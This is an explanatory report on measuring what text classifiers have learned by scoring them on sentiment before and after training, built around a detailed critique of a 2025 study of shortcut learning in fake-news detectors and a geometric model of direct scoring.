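# Testing what a classifier has learned by scoring it on an attribute it was never trained to predict

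## Shortcuts and the question of what a classifier has learned

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as news posts into "fake" and "real" or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers collect examples with the right answers attached (the labels) instead of writing the rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program's numerical settings, called weights, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Finally, the developers measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set kept out of training.

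Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not what in the input it relies on. A fake-news detector may respond to the claims in a post, but it may also respond to the tone, the topic or the publisher's house style. One way to find out is to score the classifier on something it wasn't trained to predict. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored fake-news detectors on telling positive from negative text. Similarly, other researchers have looked for information about patients' age or race in classifiers of medical images. In this report, a classifier's target task is the job it is trained for, and an attribute is a property of the input other than the training label, such as sentiment.

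### Encoder, head and loss

Most current classifiers of text and images are neural networks with two parts. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which is the input's representation. The head, made up of the final layer or layers, turns the representation into a prediction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, write the whole as ŷ = c(h(x)): the encoder h maps the input x to a vector, and the classifying part c maps that vector to the predicted label ŷ. In the simplest head for a two-way decision, c is a weighted sum squeezed into a probability:

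s = w · h(x) + b,  p(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the representation, and b is a constant. A number with a weight of zero has no effect on the answer.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The label is the only information about the developers' intentions in this calculation, so anger, topic and source affect training only to the extent that they help predict the label.

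Developers rarely train a text encoder for a task from scratch. BERT, a widely used encoder, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). This requires a lot of text but no labels. Developers then attach a new head, usually with random weights, and train for the target task.

They can do so in two ways. Fine-tuning adapts both the feature extractor (the encoder) and the head, as described in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). The alternative is to freeze the encoder, so that its weights don't change, and train only the head. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) calls this "linear probing", or "head probing" when the head is more than a weighted sum. The name can be confusing, because a probe in the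 sense used below predicts an attribute, not the target label.

If the encoder is frozen, training doesn't change its representation of a text, so a before-and-after comparison has to look for what the classifier has learned in the head. Wan and colleagues built their detectors this way, training a small network on top of frozen representations from BERT and its relative DeBERTa.

### How a shortcut gets past the test set

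Suppose half of a collection of 1,000 posts are fake, and 450 of the 500 fake posts are angry, compared with 50 of the 500 real ones. A detector that ignores the posts' claims and labels angry posts fake and the rest real gets 450 fake and 450 real posts right, or 90 per cent. Developers normally split a collection at random into training and test sets, so the test set has roughly the same proportions and the detector scores about 90 per cent there too. That score doesn't distinguish it from a detector that assesses the claims and is also right about 90 per cent of the time.

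The two score differently only when the proportions change. In a collection of 1,000 posts where 450 of the real posts are angry and 450 of the fakes are calm, the anger rule gets 100 right. The detector that weighs claims still gets about 90 per cent right, provided its mistakes are unrelated to tone. A test set that reverses the training link in this way is called a swapped split. One could also score the detectors on only the calm fakes and angry real posts in the original test set. But that requires somebody to have suspected anger and labelled the posts for it, and if the link is perfect, there are no such posts.

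Anger in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, applying it to a range of failures that different fields had described under different names. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In its toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network can therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network trained on these pictures uses location. Its score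 on similar pictures doesn't reveal this, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes are moved around.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the label to mean, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Anger might really correlate with falsehood on one platform in one year, and a moderator who only wanted a rough filter for that platform might find it useful. Anger is still a shortcut for a detector that is supposed to judge truth, because a publisher can state a falsehood calmly or report the truth angrily.

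Nothing in the training procedure discourages reliance on such cues. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) splits each document in a news corpus into veracity-bearing content c and a "provenance signature" s, the marks of style and format that its publisher leaves. If the fake and real articles come from different publishers, s carries far more information about the label inside the corpus than outside it. Minimising error on the corpus does not favour c over s, and where s is easier to extract, the learned rule will use it. Adding more articles from the same publishers does not help, because they have the same link between publisher and label.

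Cross-entropy also encourages a network to rely on easy cues. For the two-way head above, the slope of the loss with respect to the score s is p − y, where y is 1 for a fake post and 0 for a real one. Once an easy cue has brought p close to y, the slope is close to zero and the example has almost no further influence on the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss therefore encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. In the invented collection, the 100 exceptions would still produce a large loss and pull the weights towards other cues, so a real network would probably end up using a mixture. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how heavily that network relies on anger. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, notes that two models with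 identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways.

### The test in four steps

Scoring the classifier on an attribute offers a way in that does not depend on accuracy at the target task. It has four steps:

1. Choose an attribute that appears nowhere in the training labels, such as sentiment, and find a set of inputs with labels for it.
2. Score the model on the attribute before it has had any training on the target task.
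3. Train the model on the target task alone.
4. Score it on the attribute again, on the same inputs and in the same way.

The test measures the difference between the two scores. Since the classifier was not trained on sentiment labels, a better score on sentiment must have another source, and a likely one is the link between sentiment and the target label. If negative posts in the training data are mostly fake, weights that raise p(fake) for negative text lower the loss, so the classifier partly learns to detect sentiment while learning to detect fake news.

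The score from step 2 is needed because a pretrained encoder already holds a good deal of information about sentiment. To fill the gap in "the film was a complete ___ of time", a model needs some sense of whether the writer is complaining, and pretraining includes millions of such gaps. Researchers have repeatedly found sentiment information inside language models. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) looks for the layers of Meta's Llama models that best capture positive and negative polarity. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from earlier findings of a single "sentiment direction", a direction in representation space along which text runs from negative to positive. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, likewise recover polarity from two frozen Qwen models, using directions derived from a separate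 set of texts labelled for emotion. None of these models had been trained on fake-news labels. A high sentiment score after training on fake news might therefore be left over from pretraining, and only a comparison with the step 2 score can show how much the training added.

All work of this kind needs a reference point. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines an experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He notes that a new classifier can decode significant information even from the representations of a network with random weights, so a network that has learned nothing can still score above chance.

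### Direct scoring and probing

Scoring a model on an attribute can mean either direct scoring or probing. In direct scoring, researchers read the classifier's own output as a prediction of the attribute, without further training. For example, they might run the detector on a set of film reviews, count "fake" as "negative" and "real" as "positive", and measure how often it is right. In probing, they set aside the classifier's head and train a new, usually simple classifier on the frozen representation to predict the attribute from labelled examples. In Belinkov's notation, the original model f maps x to a label, f_l(x) is the representation at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to the property z.

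The "before" score may already be high for a probe on a pretrained encoder, because the probe has sentiment labels to learn from and a rich representation to learn on. Direct scoring before training uses the output of a head with random weights, which does not systematically favour the right answer. If the final layer's weights are as likely to have one sign as the other and the constant b is zero, flipping all the signs swaps every answer and turns an accuracy of 60 per cent into 40, so the average over many random heads is exactly 50 per cent. A single random head can still score well above or below that if sentiment is a prominent feature of the representation, so it is wise to average over several starts. It is also wise to fix the reading ("fake" as "negative") in advance, since choosing it afterwards would turn every score below 50 into one above.

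Probing and direct scoring have different weaknesses. A probe's score depends partly on what the probe itself learns, not only on the representation. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who give the probe a second task with randomised labels that it can solve only by memorising. The gap between its scores on the real and random tasks, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the real score to credit to the representation. Direct scoring avoids this problem because it uses no probe, but a two-way output gives only a single scale, which is poorly suited to an attribute with many values, such as age. Direct scoring can also miss an attribute entirely if the classifier holds the information but its output does not reflect it. Both methods can find only attributes that somebody chose to test for.

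### Encoded and used

An attribute is encoded if a probe can recover it from the representation, and used if the classifier's predictions depend on it. An attribute can be encoded without being used. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, the first tracking whether a post names a source and the second tracking its sentiment, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe will recover sentiment perfectly from the second number, but the head multiplies that number by zero, so changing it would not alter any prediction.

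The two ideas are easy to confuse because real networks have hundreds of such numbers, none of them labeled. Elazar and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that information can be extracted, but is no evidence for or against the model's use of it. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. They also warn against concluding from a probe's poor performance that the attribute is absent, because the information may be there in a form that a simple probe cannot read. Showing that the model uses an attribute requires intervening on the model. Elazar and colleagues remove the attribute from the representation, an operation known as erasure, and test whether performance on the main task drops.

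Direct scoring comes closer than probing to measuring what information the classifier uses. Information that the head ignores cannot raise a direct score, because the score is computed from the head's output. But the score is still only a correlation between that output and the sentiment labels of a particular set of texts. The output might track something that tends to accompany sentiment in those texts, such as slang or exclamation marks.

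### Why sentiment is a natural suspect

For years, designers of fake-news detectors deliberately used sentiment as a feature. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, trace the practice to an early study of online credibility by Castillo and colleagues, who found the share of sentiment words and exclamation marks useful. Ajao and colleagues later added the ratio of negative to positive words, and Giachanou and colleagues added a fuller set of features from emotion dictionaries. *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024), a survey, gives the usual rationale, that strong polarity in a text indicates bias and questionable credibility. *An Emotion-Aware Multi-Task Approach to Fake News and Rumour Detection* (2022) trains a single model to both recognise emotions and detect rumours.

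Zhang and colleagues' system scores emotion explicitly. For "I am not very joyful today", it looks up "joyful" in a dictionary, takes its frequency (one word in six), doubles it for "very", reverses the sign for "not", and records a happiness score of −1/3. It computes similar scores for readers' comments and passes both sets to the detector. One of their examples of a fake post is a furious account of a family killed in a house demolition, with a "disgusting" local government covering it up. Another cheerfully celebrates the resignation of Japan's prime minister. So even in the work that recommends emotion as a feature, the link between falsehood and any one emotion is loose. Wan and colleagues object that positive or negative emotion does not determine whether content is true, so an emotional feature that raises accuracy on the usual benchmarks may be a shortcut.

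Anyone could see from an older system's list of features that it relied on emotion. A detector built on a pretrained encoder has no such list. The encoder's output contains information about sentiment, and if that information helps predict the training labels, the head can learn to use it without anyone having decided that it should.

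## The fake-news experiment: detectors scored on sentiment before and after training

*Truth over Tricks*, which Wan and colleagues released in June 2025, is mostly about how badly fake-news detectors do when a misleading cue's link to truth reverses. The sentiment test is a small follow-up, with one figure and a few sentences, and they don't mention it in their abstract for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where they presented the work. They had trained detectors on emotionally rewritten news and found that accuracy collapsed when the link between sentiment and truth flipped. They ran the sentiment test to find out what the detectors had learned instead of truth.

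### The collections and the detectors

The experiments use 16 collections of fake and real texts. Fourteen already existed, and they include rumours on Twitter, celebrity gossip, vaccine posts and full-length articles. Wan and colleagues took at most 1,000 items from each collection, usually half fake and half real, and split them into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 6:2:2, so a full-sized collection provides only 600 training texts. Average text length ranges from 11 words in one collection to almost 1,100 in another.

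The researchers built the other two collections, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, to test knowledge of facts. They took questions with known answers, had a language model invent a plausible wrong answer to each, and used grammar rules to turn both answers into statements. One true statement is "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972", and a fake version would give another date. The two look alike, so a detector has to know the fact to tell them apart. BERT got 58.5 and 54.5 per cent right on these collections and DeBERTa got 66.0 and 61.5, compared with 50 for guessing. On AntiVax, a collection of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, BERT got 90.5 and DeBERTa 93.0. The gap suggests that the high scores on ordinary collections depend little on factual knowledge.

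The researchers trained five of the study's seven detectors. Two use BERT or DeBERTa as a frozen encoder and a small network with 512 hidden units as the head. The other three were designed to reduce bias. CMTR classifies summaries of the texts, while DisC and CATCH are meant to separate features that determine the label from features that only accompany it. The researchers trained each of the five detectors five times and reported the best run. They asked the remaining two, the language models Mistral and Llama 3, whether each claim was true, without training them.

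### Tying sentiment to the label

To control sentiment, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to rewrite every item twice, once to be emotionally positive and once to be negative, without changing the content. One original post claims to show a shark on a freeway in Houston. In the positive version the sighting is a "fin-tastic surprise", and in the negative version it is "absolutely disgusting".

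Because every item exists in both versions, the researchers can choose which sentiment goes with which label. In one swapped split, all the fake texts in the training and validation sets are negative and all the real ones are positive, while in the test set the pairing is reversed. The researchers also ran the opposite arrangement, with positive fake texts in training, and averaged the two results, so any natural leaning of fake news towards one sentiment should make little difference to the average.

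Developers use the validation set to pick the best version of a detector from different points in training. Here, that set has the same link between sentiment and label as the training set, so the choice favours the version that follows sentiment most closely. A developer unaware of the shortcut would choose the same way.

### Checks on the rewriting

A fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret if the rewriting had changed which claims were true or removed the evidence detectors normally use. The researchers compared the originals with their rewrites, word by word and by meaning, and found them far more similar than randomly matched texts.

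They also asked three annotators whether the two texts in a pair described the same fact. The annotators saw 100 pairs of an original and its rewrite, and 100 pairs of unrelated texts. They gave the expected answer 94, 87 and 92.5 per cent of the time, or 91.2 per cent on average. Unrelated texts are easy to tell apart, so this average may overstate how often the rewrites kept the facts. If all the unexpected answers concerned rewrites, the average annotator thought that about 18 of the 100 rewrites had changed the facts. The sample also mixed every kind of rewriting in the study, with no separate figure for the sentiment rewrites. One prompt asked for a whole news story based on a single sentence, which the researchers note adds many invented details.

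The most useful check was to train and test the detectors on rewritten texts in which sentiment and label were not linked. Averaged over the 16 collections, BERT scores about 73 per cent on these texts and DeBERTa about 74, compared with 78.1 and 80.2 on the originals. Wan and colleagues call such changes minor, which is fair for the average, though DeBERTa drops from 99.0 to 78.1 on the FakeNews collection. Rewriting alone therefore lowers the average score by roughly five to seven points, so a much larger fall must come from the link between sentiment and label.

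### The fall in accuracy

The fall was far larger on the swapped split. The table shows average accuracy (%) across the 16 collections for sentiment and for four other attributes that the researchers had Llama write into the texts.

| Texts | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Positive or negative, no link to the label | 73 | 74 |
| Positive or negative, swapped split | 9.1 | 19.2 |
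| Formal or informal, swapped split | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Simple or complex words, swapped split | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Young or elderly author, swapped split | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Male or female author, swapped split | 74.3 | 74.0 |

BERT's score of 9.1 per cent is much more informative than a score of 50 per cent would be. If the rewriting had only removed the evidence of truth, the detectors would have been left guessing, which gets about half the answers right. A detector that is wrong nine times out of ten must be relying on a feature that reliably indicates the wrong answer. Reversing all of BERT's answers would give an accuracy of 90.9 per cent.

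The rewrites by author work as an unplanned control. The researchers told Llama to write as a young or an elderly person, or as a man or a woman, and then swapped the link in the same way. But annotators could not tell the versions apart. Their agreement with the intended attribute was close to zero, compared with 0.902 for tone and word choice, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy stayed within about six points of the original scores. Rewriting by a language model followed by a swap is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The texts also need to contain a difference that a detector can pick up. However, Llama often refused to rewrite misinformation under these prompts. Any refusals left in the data would have marked texts as fake in both training and test, which would have helped keep accuracy up.

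Methods designed to reduce bias gave little protection. On the sentiment split, CMTR scored 10.7 per cent, DisC 8.9 and CATCH 17.0. The detectors also became more confident as their predictions got worse, which fits a detector that relies on a clear cue and does not treat the swapped texts as difficult.

The averages hide large differences between collections. DeBERTa got only 2.5 and 2.8 per cent right on the two factual collections, where it had little besides sentiment to go on. On two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle, it still got 58.0 and 74.2 per cent right, after scoring 99.0 on the originals of both. It may have relied less on sentiment there because those collections have other strong surface cues. In one of them, an automatic classifier rates 459 of the 500 real texts as subjective in style, but only 194 of the 500 fakes. The Kaggle results therefore don't show that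 good evidence of truth protects a detector from the sentiment shortcut. A high starting score didn't guarantee a small drop either, since DeBERTa fell from 99.0 to 15.6 on FakeNews.

The prompted language models' scores hardly changed. Mistral went from 53.9 to 51.9 per cent and Llama 3 from 58.8 to 52.6. Wan and colleagues conclude that such models are less prone to superficial correlations, but the comparison does not support this. These models were not trained on the rewritten news, so they could not have learned the link or been misled when it was swapped. For them, the swapped split is the same test as the rewritten texts without a link, and their scores on the two are identical in every collection. Their low original scores also left little room for a drop.

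### Scoring the detectors on sentiment

The swapped split shows that the detectors respond to something that changes with the rewriting, but it doesn't show that this is sentiment. Llama begins the positive version of the shark post with "Wow" and the negative one with "Ugh", and a detector could learn a handful of Llama's stock phrases without learning anything more general about positive and negative language.

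In another condition, the researchers gave Llama three general prompts asking for a paraphrase, a calm and convincing rewrite, or a news story. They used different prompts for fake and real texts in training and swapped them in the test. BERT fell to 17.3 per cent and DeBERTa to 11.2, although none of the prompts asked for a positive or negative text. The detectors evidently learn to recognise whatever traces a prompt leaves.

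To find out what DeBERTa detectors had learned from the sentiment rewrites, Wan and colleagues scored them on the sentiment of texts from two other sources, before and after training. One was SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The other was MTEB, a large benchmark for text representations, though the researchers do not specify which of its datasets they used. They drew 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each source, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose by up to 26.7 per cent after training.

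The researchers did not use sentiment labels for training, so this is direct scoring rather than probing. The film reviews were not written by Llama and are not about news, so stock phrases from the rewrites would be of limited use. A rise on these reviews is therefore better evidence that the detectors respond to sentiment than the collapse on the swapped split is. The rise is also far too large to be due to chance in sampling the texts, which would typically move a score by about one percentage point with 2,000 texts in each set.

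Because the encoder was frozen, the head only learned to use information from pretraining to answer "fake" or "real". The rise in the sentiment score therefore does not show that training on fake news made DeBERTa better at representing sentiment.

### Details that remain unclear

Wan and colleagues do not make clear whether the rise of 26.7 per cent is relative or in percentage points. If the detector started at 50 per cent, a relative rise would take it to about 63 per cent, and a rise in points to about 77. The rise is probably relative, because they generally give relative changes elsewhere. For example, they describe DeBERTa's fall from 80.2 to 6.4 per cent on the word-choice split as a drop of 92.0 per cent, although the difference is 73.8 points. "Up to" also means that 26.7 is the largest rise they found, and they do not give figures for the smaller ones in the text.

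It is also unclear what "before" means. Since training changes only the head, a detector before training would naturally be the frozen encoder with a random head, and the researchers' description of testing detectors "before and after training" under the sentiment condition fits this. But in a neighbouring figure, about how well detectors' confidence matches their accuracy, "before" refers to detectors that had already been trained normally on the original texts. If it means the same in the sentiment test, the comparison is more demanding, because the starting score would already reflect whatever a detector learns about sentiment from ordinary fake news, whereas with a random head the rise includes everything that training adds.

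The researchers also do not explain how they converted "fake" and "real" into sentiment labels. They trained some detectors on data that paired "fake" with negative text and others on data that paired it with positive text. Suppose that each kind gets 70 per cent of the sentiment labels right when "fake" is read as the sentiment it was paired with in training. If the researchers had read "fake" as "negative" throughout, one kind would have scored 70 and the other 30, and the average would have been 50, with no rise. They must therefore have adjusted the reading to the pairing, used only one pairing, or chosen whichever reading gave the better score. Choosing the better score would inflate the result, especially if they did so only for the scores taken after training. Their notation weakly suggests that they read "fake" as "positive", because they write 1 for both and a program that simply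 compared the numbers would treat them as a match. But their main example of a shortcut pairs fake news with negative text.

The paper also doesn't state which of the 16 collections the detectors were trained on for this test. AntiVax is a likely candidate because the accompanying experiments use it. The choice matters because DeBERTa's reliance on the rewritten sentiment varied so much between collections. A detector trained on one of the factual collections might score higher on film reviews than one trained on a Kaggle collection.

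The most important omission is a control detector trained on the same rewritten news but with no link between sentiment and label. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the link and how much from training on fake news in general. To check the rewriting, the researchers had already trained detectors on rewritten texts without a link, so this control would have taken little extra work. They do not report scoring any of those detectors on SST-2.

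### Accuracy during training and with a weaker link

Two further experiments, both with DeBERTa on AntiVax, support the idea that the detector was learning the link. In one, the researchers tracked accuracy on the swapped test set during training, averaged over five runs, and found that it fell as training went on. They interpret this as the detector overfitting to shortcuts instead of learning to judge truth. A detector with a random head starts near 50 per cent, and its accuracy on the swapped test set will fall from there if it learns only the sentiment link, so the decline does not show that the detector first learned to judge truth and then forgot. "Overfitting" is slightly misleading, since it usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and does poorly on new ones of the same kind, whereas this detector would do very well on new texts with the same sentiment link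 as the training set.

In the other experiment, they varied the strength of the link between sentiment and label. They kept the test set the same and replaced a growing share of the training and validation texts with texts that had the test set's pairing. With no replacements, the link in the training data is the wrong way round for every test item. At 50 per cent, sentiment carries no information about the label, and above that it increasingly helps. Accuracy rose sharply with the share and approached 100 per cent at the highest shares for most kinds of rewriting, though not for the author rewrites. The shortcut raised DeBERTa's accuracy above the 93.0 per cent it scores on the original AntiVax posts.

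In the main design, every fake text has one sentiment and every real text the other, which is unlikely in an ordinary collection. The rise in scores on film reviews therefore shows that detectors can learn sentiment when it perfectly matches the label, but not how much ordinary detectors have learned about it. Scoring a detector on SST-2 at each strength of the link between sentiment and label would have shown how the rise depends on that link, and the detector from the midpoint of that range could have served as the missing control.

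### Sentiment in the original texts

The researchers also looked for shortcuts in the original texts. They used automatic classifiers to label the texts by sentiment, style and topic, and used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. They report that fake and real texts are largely similar on these attributes, and infer that the attributes have no causal link to truth and are potential shortcuts. But similarity is evidence against a shortcut in that collection, because a detector could not learn to tell fake texts from real ones by sentiment alone if both had the same mix of sentiments.

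In some collections, though, fake and real posts differ considerably in sentiment. The AntiVax sample contains 295 tweets that the classifier rates as negative, and 239 of them, or 81 per cent, are fake. Of the 285 positive ones, 223 are real. In Twitter16, a collection of rumours, the pattern is reversed, with 43 of the 63 positive posts fake, compared with 34 of the 97 negative ones. A detector could therefore learn to treat negative text as fake from one collection and as real from another.

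To test whether detectors pick up such links, the researchers selected original texts with one pairing for training and texts with the opposite pairing for the test. A detector trained on a random selection of the same size served as the control. In the sentiment version, DeBERTa's accuracy was lower than the control's in 13 of the 16 collections. One of the largest falls was in Pheme, another collection of rumours, where the control got 26 of 29 test items right and the detector trained on the selected texts got only 9. In AntiVax the difference was small despite the strong natural link there, with the control getting 49 of 51 right and the other detector 46.

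These results are the closest the study comes to evidence about ordinary text, but they are shaky. Leaving out texts with neutral sentiment and sorting the rest by pairing leaves very little data. Twitter16 has eight test items, so its fall from 75 to 25 per cent is a fall from six correct answers to two. The style test sets in the Celebrity and COCO collections have only two items each. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that randomness may explain some of the results, so they ran everything five times and reported the best run. Picking the best run doesn't remove the randomness, and it raises all the scores, especially the most erratic ones.

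Some of the control scores are also strange. BERT's control got none of the 16 FakeNews test items right, whereas the detector trained on the selected texts got nine. On the style split of Streaming-Misinfo, DeBERTa's control scored 97.8 per cent, although DeBERTa normally reaches only 61.5 on that collection. Such scores could easily occur if nearly all the items in a test set had the same label, because a detector that favoured that label would score very high and one that favoured the other would score very low. If so, some of the reported falls may reflect a change in the proportion of fake texts rather than in the attribute. Selecting the training texts by pairing also creates a perfect link between the attribute and the label, even if each text is authentic, whereas an ordinary detector trains on the weaker link in the whole collection.

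### Rewriting the sentiment out again

A language model that can add sentiment to a text may also be able to remove it. Wan and colleagues propose using one to rewrite every text before training and again before use. They tried paraphrases, summaries restricted to the facts, and versions in a neutral tone. On the sentiment split, BERT's average accuracy rose from 9.1 per cent to 14.7 with paraphrases, 34.9 with neutral versions and 40.0 with summaries. DeBERTa's rose from 19.2 to 22.7, 44.0 and 45.4 respectively.

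The pattern suggests that sentiment caused much of the collapse. Paraphrases helped least, and according to the researchers' sentiment classifier, they kept the injected sentiment that summaries and neutral versions removed. This comparison comes close to testing the effect of sentiment alone, though summaries also remove much else from a text.

Rewriting the texts a second time is a weaker remedy than the relative figures suggest. Wan and colleagues report BERT's gain from summaries as 340.7 per cent, but a detector that is 40 per cent accurate is still wrong more often than right. Some trace of the original link between sentiment and label must have survived the second rewriting. Combining methods worked better. On AntiVax, DeBERTa scored 44.8 per cent with neutral versions, 58.0 with summaries and 69.2 with both. It scored 89.5 on the same collection when the rewritten texts had no link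 between sentiment and label.

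## What a rise in accuracy implies

When a fake-news detector gets better at sorting film reviews into positive and negative, training has changed how its output relates to sentiment, or to something that accompanies sentiment. We can't tell from the score alone which of these happened, or how closely the output follows sentiment. A simplified model helps show why. Its numbers, like those of the invented detectors further on, are made up for illustration.

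### A geometric model of direct scoring

A representation of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space. Suppose the points for positive texts form a bell-shaped cloud around one centre, and the points for negative texts form an identical cloud around another. The line through the two centres is the sentiment direction. Along this line, the centres lie at +m and −m from their midpoint. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the clouds overlap less as m grows.

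A linear head measures how far a point lies along a direction of its own, w, and answers according to which side of a boundary the point falls on. Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint, and w points towards the answer that counts as "positive", at an angle t to the sentiment direction. Along w, the centres lie at +m cos t and −m cos t, and the spread is still 1. The share of texts on the correct side is therefore

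accuracy = Φ(m cos t)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With m = 2, the formula gives these scores:

| Angle t | cos t | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 97.7 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 84.1 |
| 75.5° | 0.25 | 69.1 |
| 90° | 0 | 50.0 |

A head can point 60 degrees away from the sentiment direction and still get 84 per cent right. The largest rise Wan and colleagues reported was 26.7 per cent. If their detectors started at 50 per cent accuracy, that rise would correspond to an angle of about 80 degrees if the figure is relative, or about 69 degrees if it is in percentage points.

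Those angles depend on m, which direct scoring doesn't measure. A good linear probe measures it, because the probe finds the best direction and so scores about Φ(m). Applying the inverse of Φ to both scores, then dividing the direct result by the probe's, gives cos t. If a detector scores 69.1 per cent directly and a probe on the same encoder scores 97.7, cos t is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25, so the detector makes little use of plentiful information about sentiment. If the probe scores only 75, cos t is 0.5 / 0.67, or about 0.74, so the detector makes heavy use of the little information there is. A probe's score is therefore worth reporting next to the direct score.

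The assumption that the boundary passes through the midpoint matters too. Training placed the boundary for news, and both clouds of film reviews may lie off to one side of it. Suppose a head points exactly along the sentiment direction, but both clouds have moved 3 units towards the "positive" side. The head then gets almost every positive review right but only 16 per cent of the negative ones, for an accuracy of 58 per cent. Accuracy can therefore stay flat even when the head responds strongly to sentiment. One remedy is to ignore the boundary and measure how often a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which for this head is 99.8 per cent of the time.

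### What untrained heads score

A head with random weights points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the sentiment direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. With m = 2, accuracy therefore averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. About 19 in 20 random heads would score between 44% and 56%.

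Real representations are less even than this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models with 768-dimensional representations, including BERT, and found that between one and five dimensions dominate the usual measures of similarity between words. These "rogue" dimensions have averages far from zero and unusually high variance. In the final layer of the model XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.1 and typically vary by less than 1.

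Unevenness can either narrow or widen the range of accuracies among random heads. A dimension that averages 180 adds a large constant to every text's score. If nothing corrects for it, a random head will usually give all texts the same answer, and so score exactly 50 per cent on a balanced test. But if a few directions contain most of the spread and sentiment is one of them, accuracy varies widely between random heads. How widely depends on the distance from each centre to the midpoint relative to the total spread over all directions. In the even model this ratio is 2/√768, or 0.07. If only ten directions had much spread, it would be 2/√10, or 0.63, and about a third of random heads would score above 74 or below 26 per cent.

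*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction separating right from wrong answers without using any labels. It is mainly for yes–no questions, but can also treat "positive" and "negative" as the two possible answers about a text. A follow-up post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored the random directions from which the method starts, without training them, and they averaged 75 per cent on some easy datasets. The post concludes that researchers should compare their results with those of random directions, because comparing them with 50 per cent is misleading.

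In a reply, one of the method's creators doubted that random directions do so well for most models and datasets. One of the two models in the post had special training in answering questions, which probably makes the relevant direction prominent. He also noted that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the errors to a fifth. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who doesn't know how prominent sentiment is in a particular encoder still has to measure what untrained heads score on it.

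### Which answer counts as "positive"

Part of that 75 per cent comes from the way the method is scored. The method can't distinguish a direction that gets every answer right from one that gets every answer wrong, so researchers may reverse all the answers when accuracy is below 50 per cent.

Direct scoring raises the same issue, because "fake" can be read as "negative" or "positive". In the geometric model, switching between these readings changes the sign of cos t, and because Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), a score of 80 becomes 20. The two scores are therefore equally informative, and a score is more informative the further it is from 50.

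Choosing the better reading after scoring raises the average score of untrained heads above 50 per cent. The average rises to only 52.3 per cent in the even model with 768 dimensions, but to about 68.5 per cent in the uneven model with ten directions. If a study of the uneven model used a fixed reading for the score before training and the better reading for the score after it, it could show a rise of more than 18 points for a detector that had learned nothing.

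A random head can still score above chance when researchers choose the reading (which sentiment "fake" counts as) on half of the texts and score the detector on the other half. If the head's output happens to correlate with sentiment, it does so in the same direction on both halves, so the reading chosen on one half also raises the score on the other. Researchers can either take the reading from the training data, where they know which sentiment went with "fake", or choose the reading in the same way for a large set of untrained heads and compare the results.

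Researchers who control the link, as Wan and colleagues did, can also measure its effect without a "before" score by training two detectors with opposite pairings and interpreting their outputs the same way. Suppose that "fake" is read as "negative" for both, and that the detector trained on negative fakes scores 75 per cent while the one trained on positive fakes scores 35. The effect of the pairing is half the gap between them, or 20 points. Their average, 55, suggests a lean of 5 points that both detectors share, perhaps because actual fake news in that collection tends to be negative.

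### Different detectors behind the same score

In the model, the two clouds differ only in sentiment, but real positive and negative reviews also differ in vocabulary, length and the kinds of film discussed. A head that responds to any of these differences can score above 50 per cent. The next example uses three invented detectors, tested on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts, with "fake" read as "negative".

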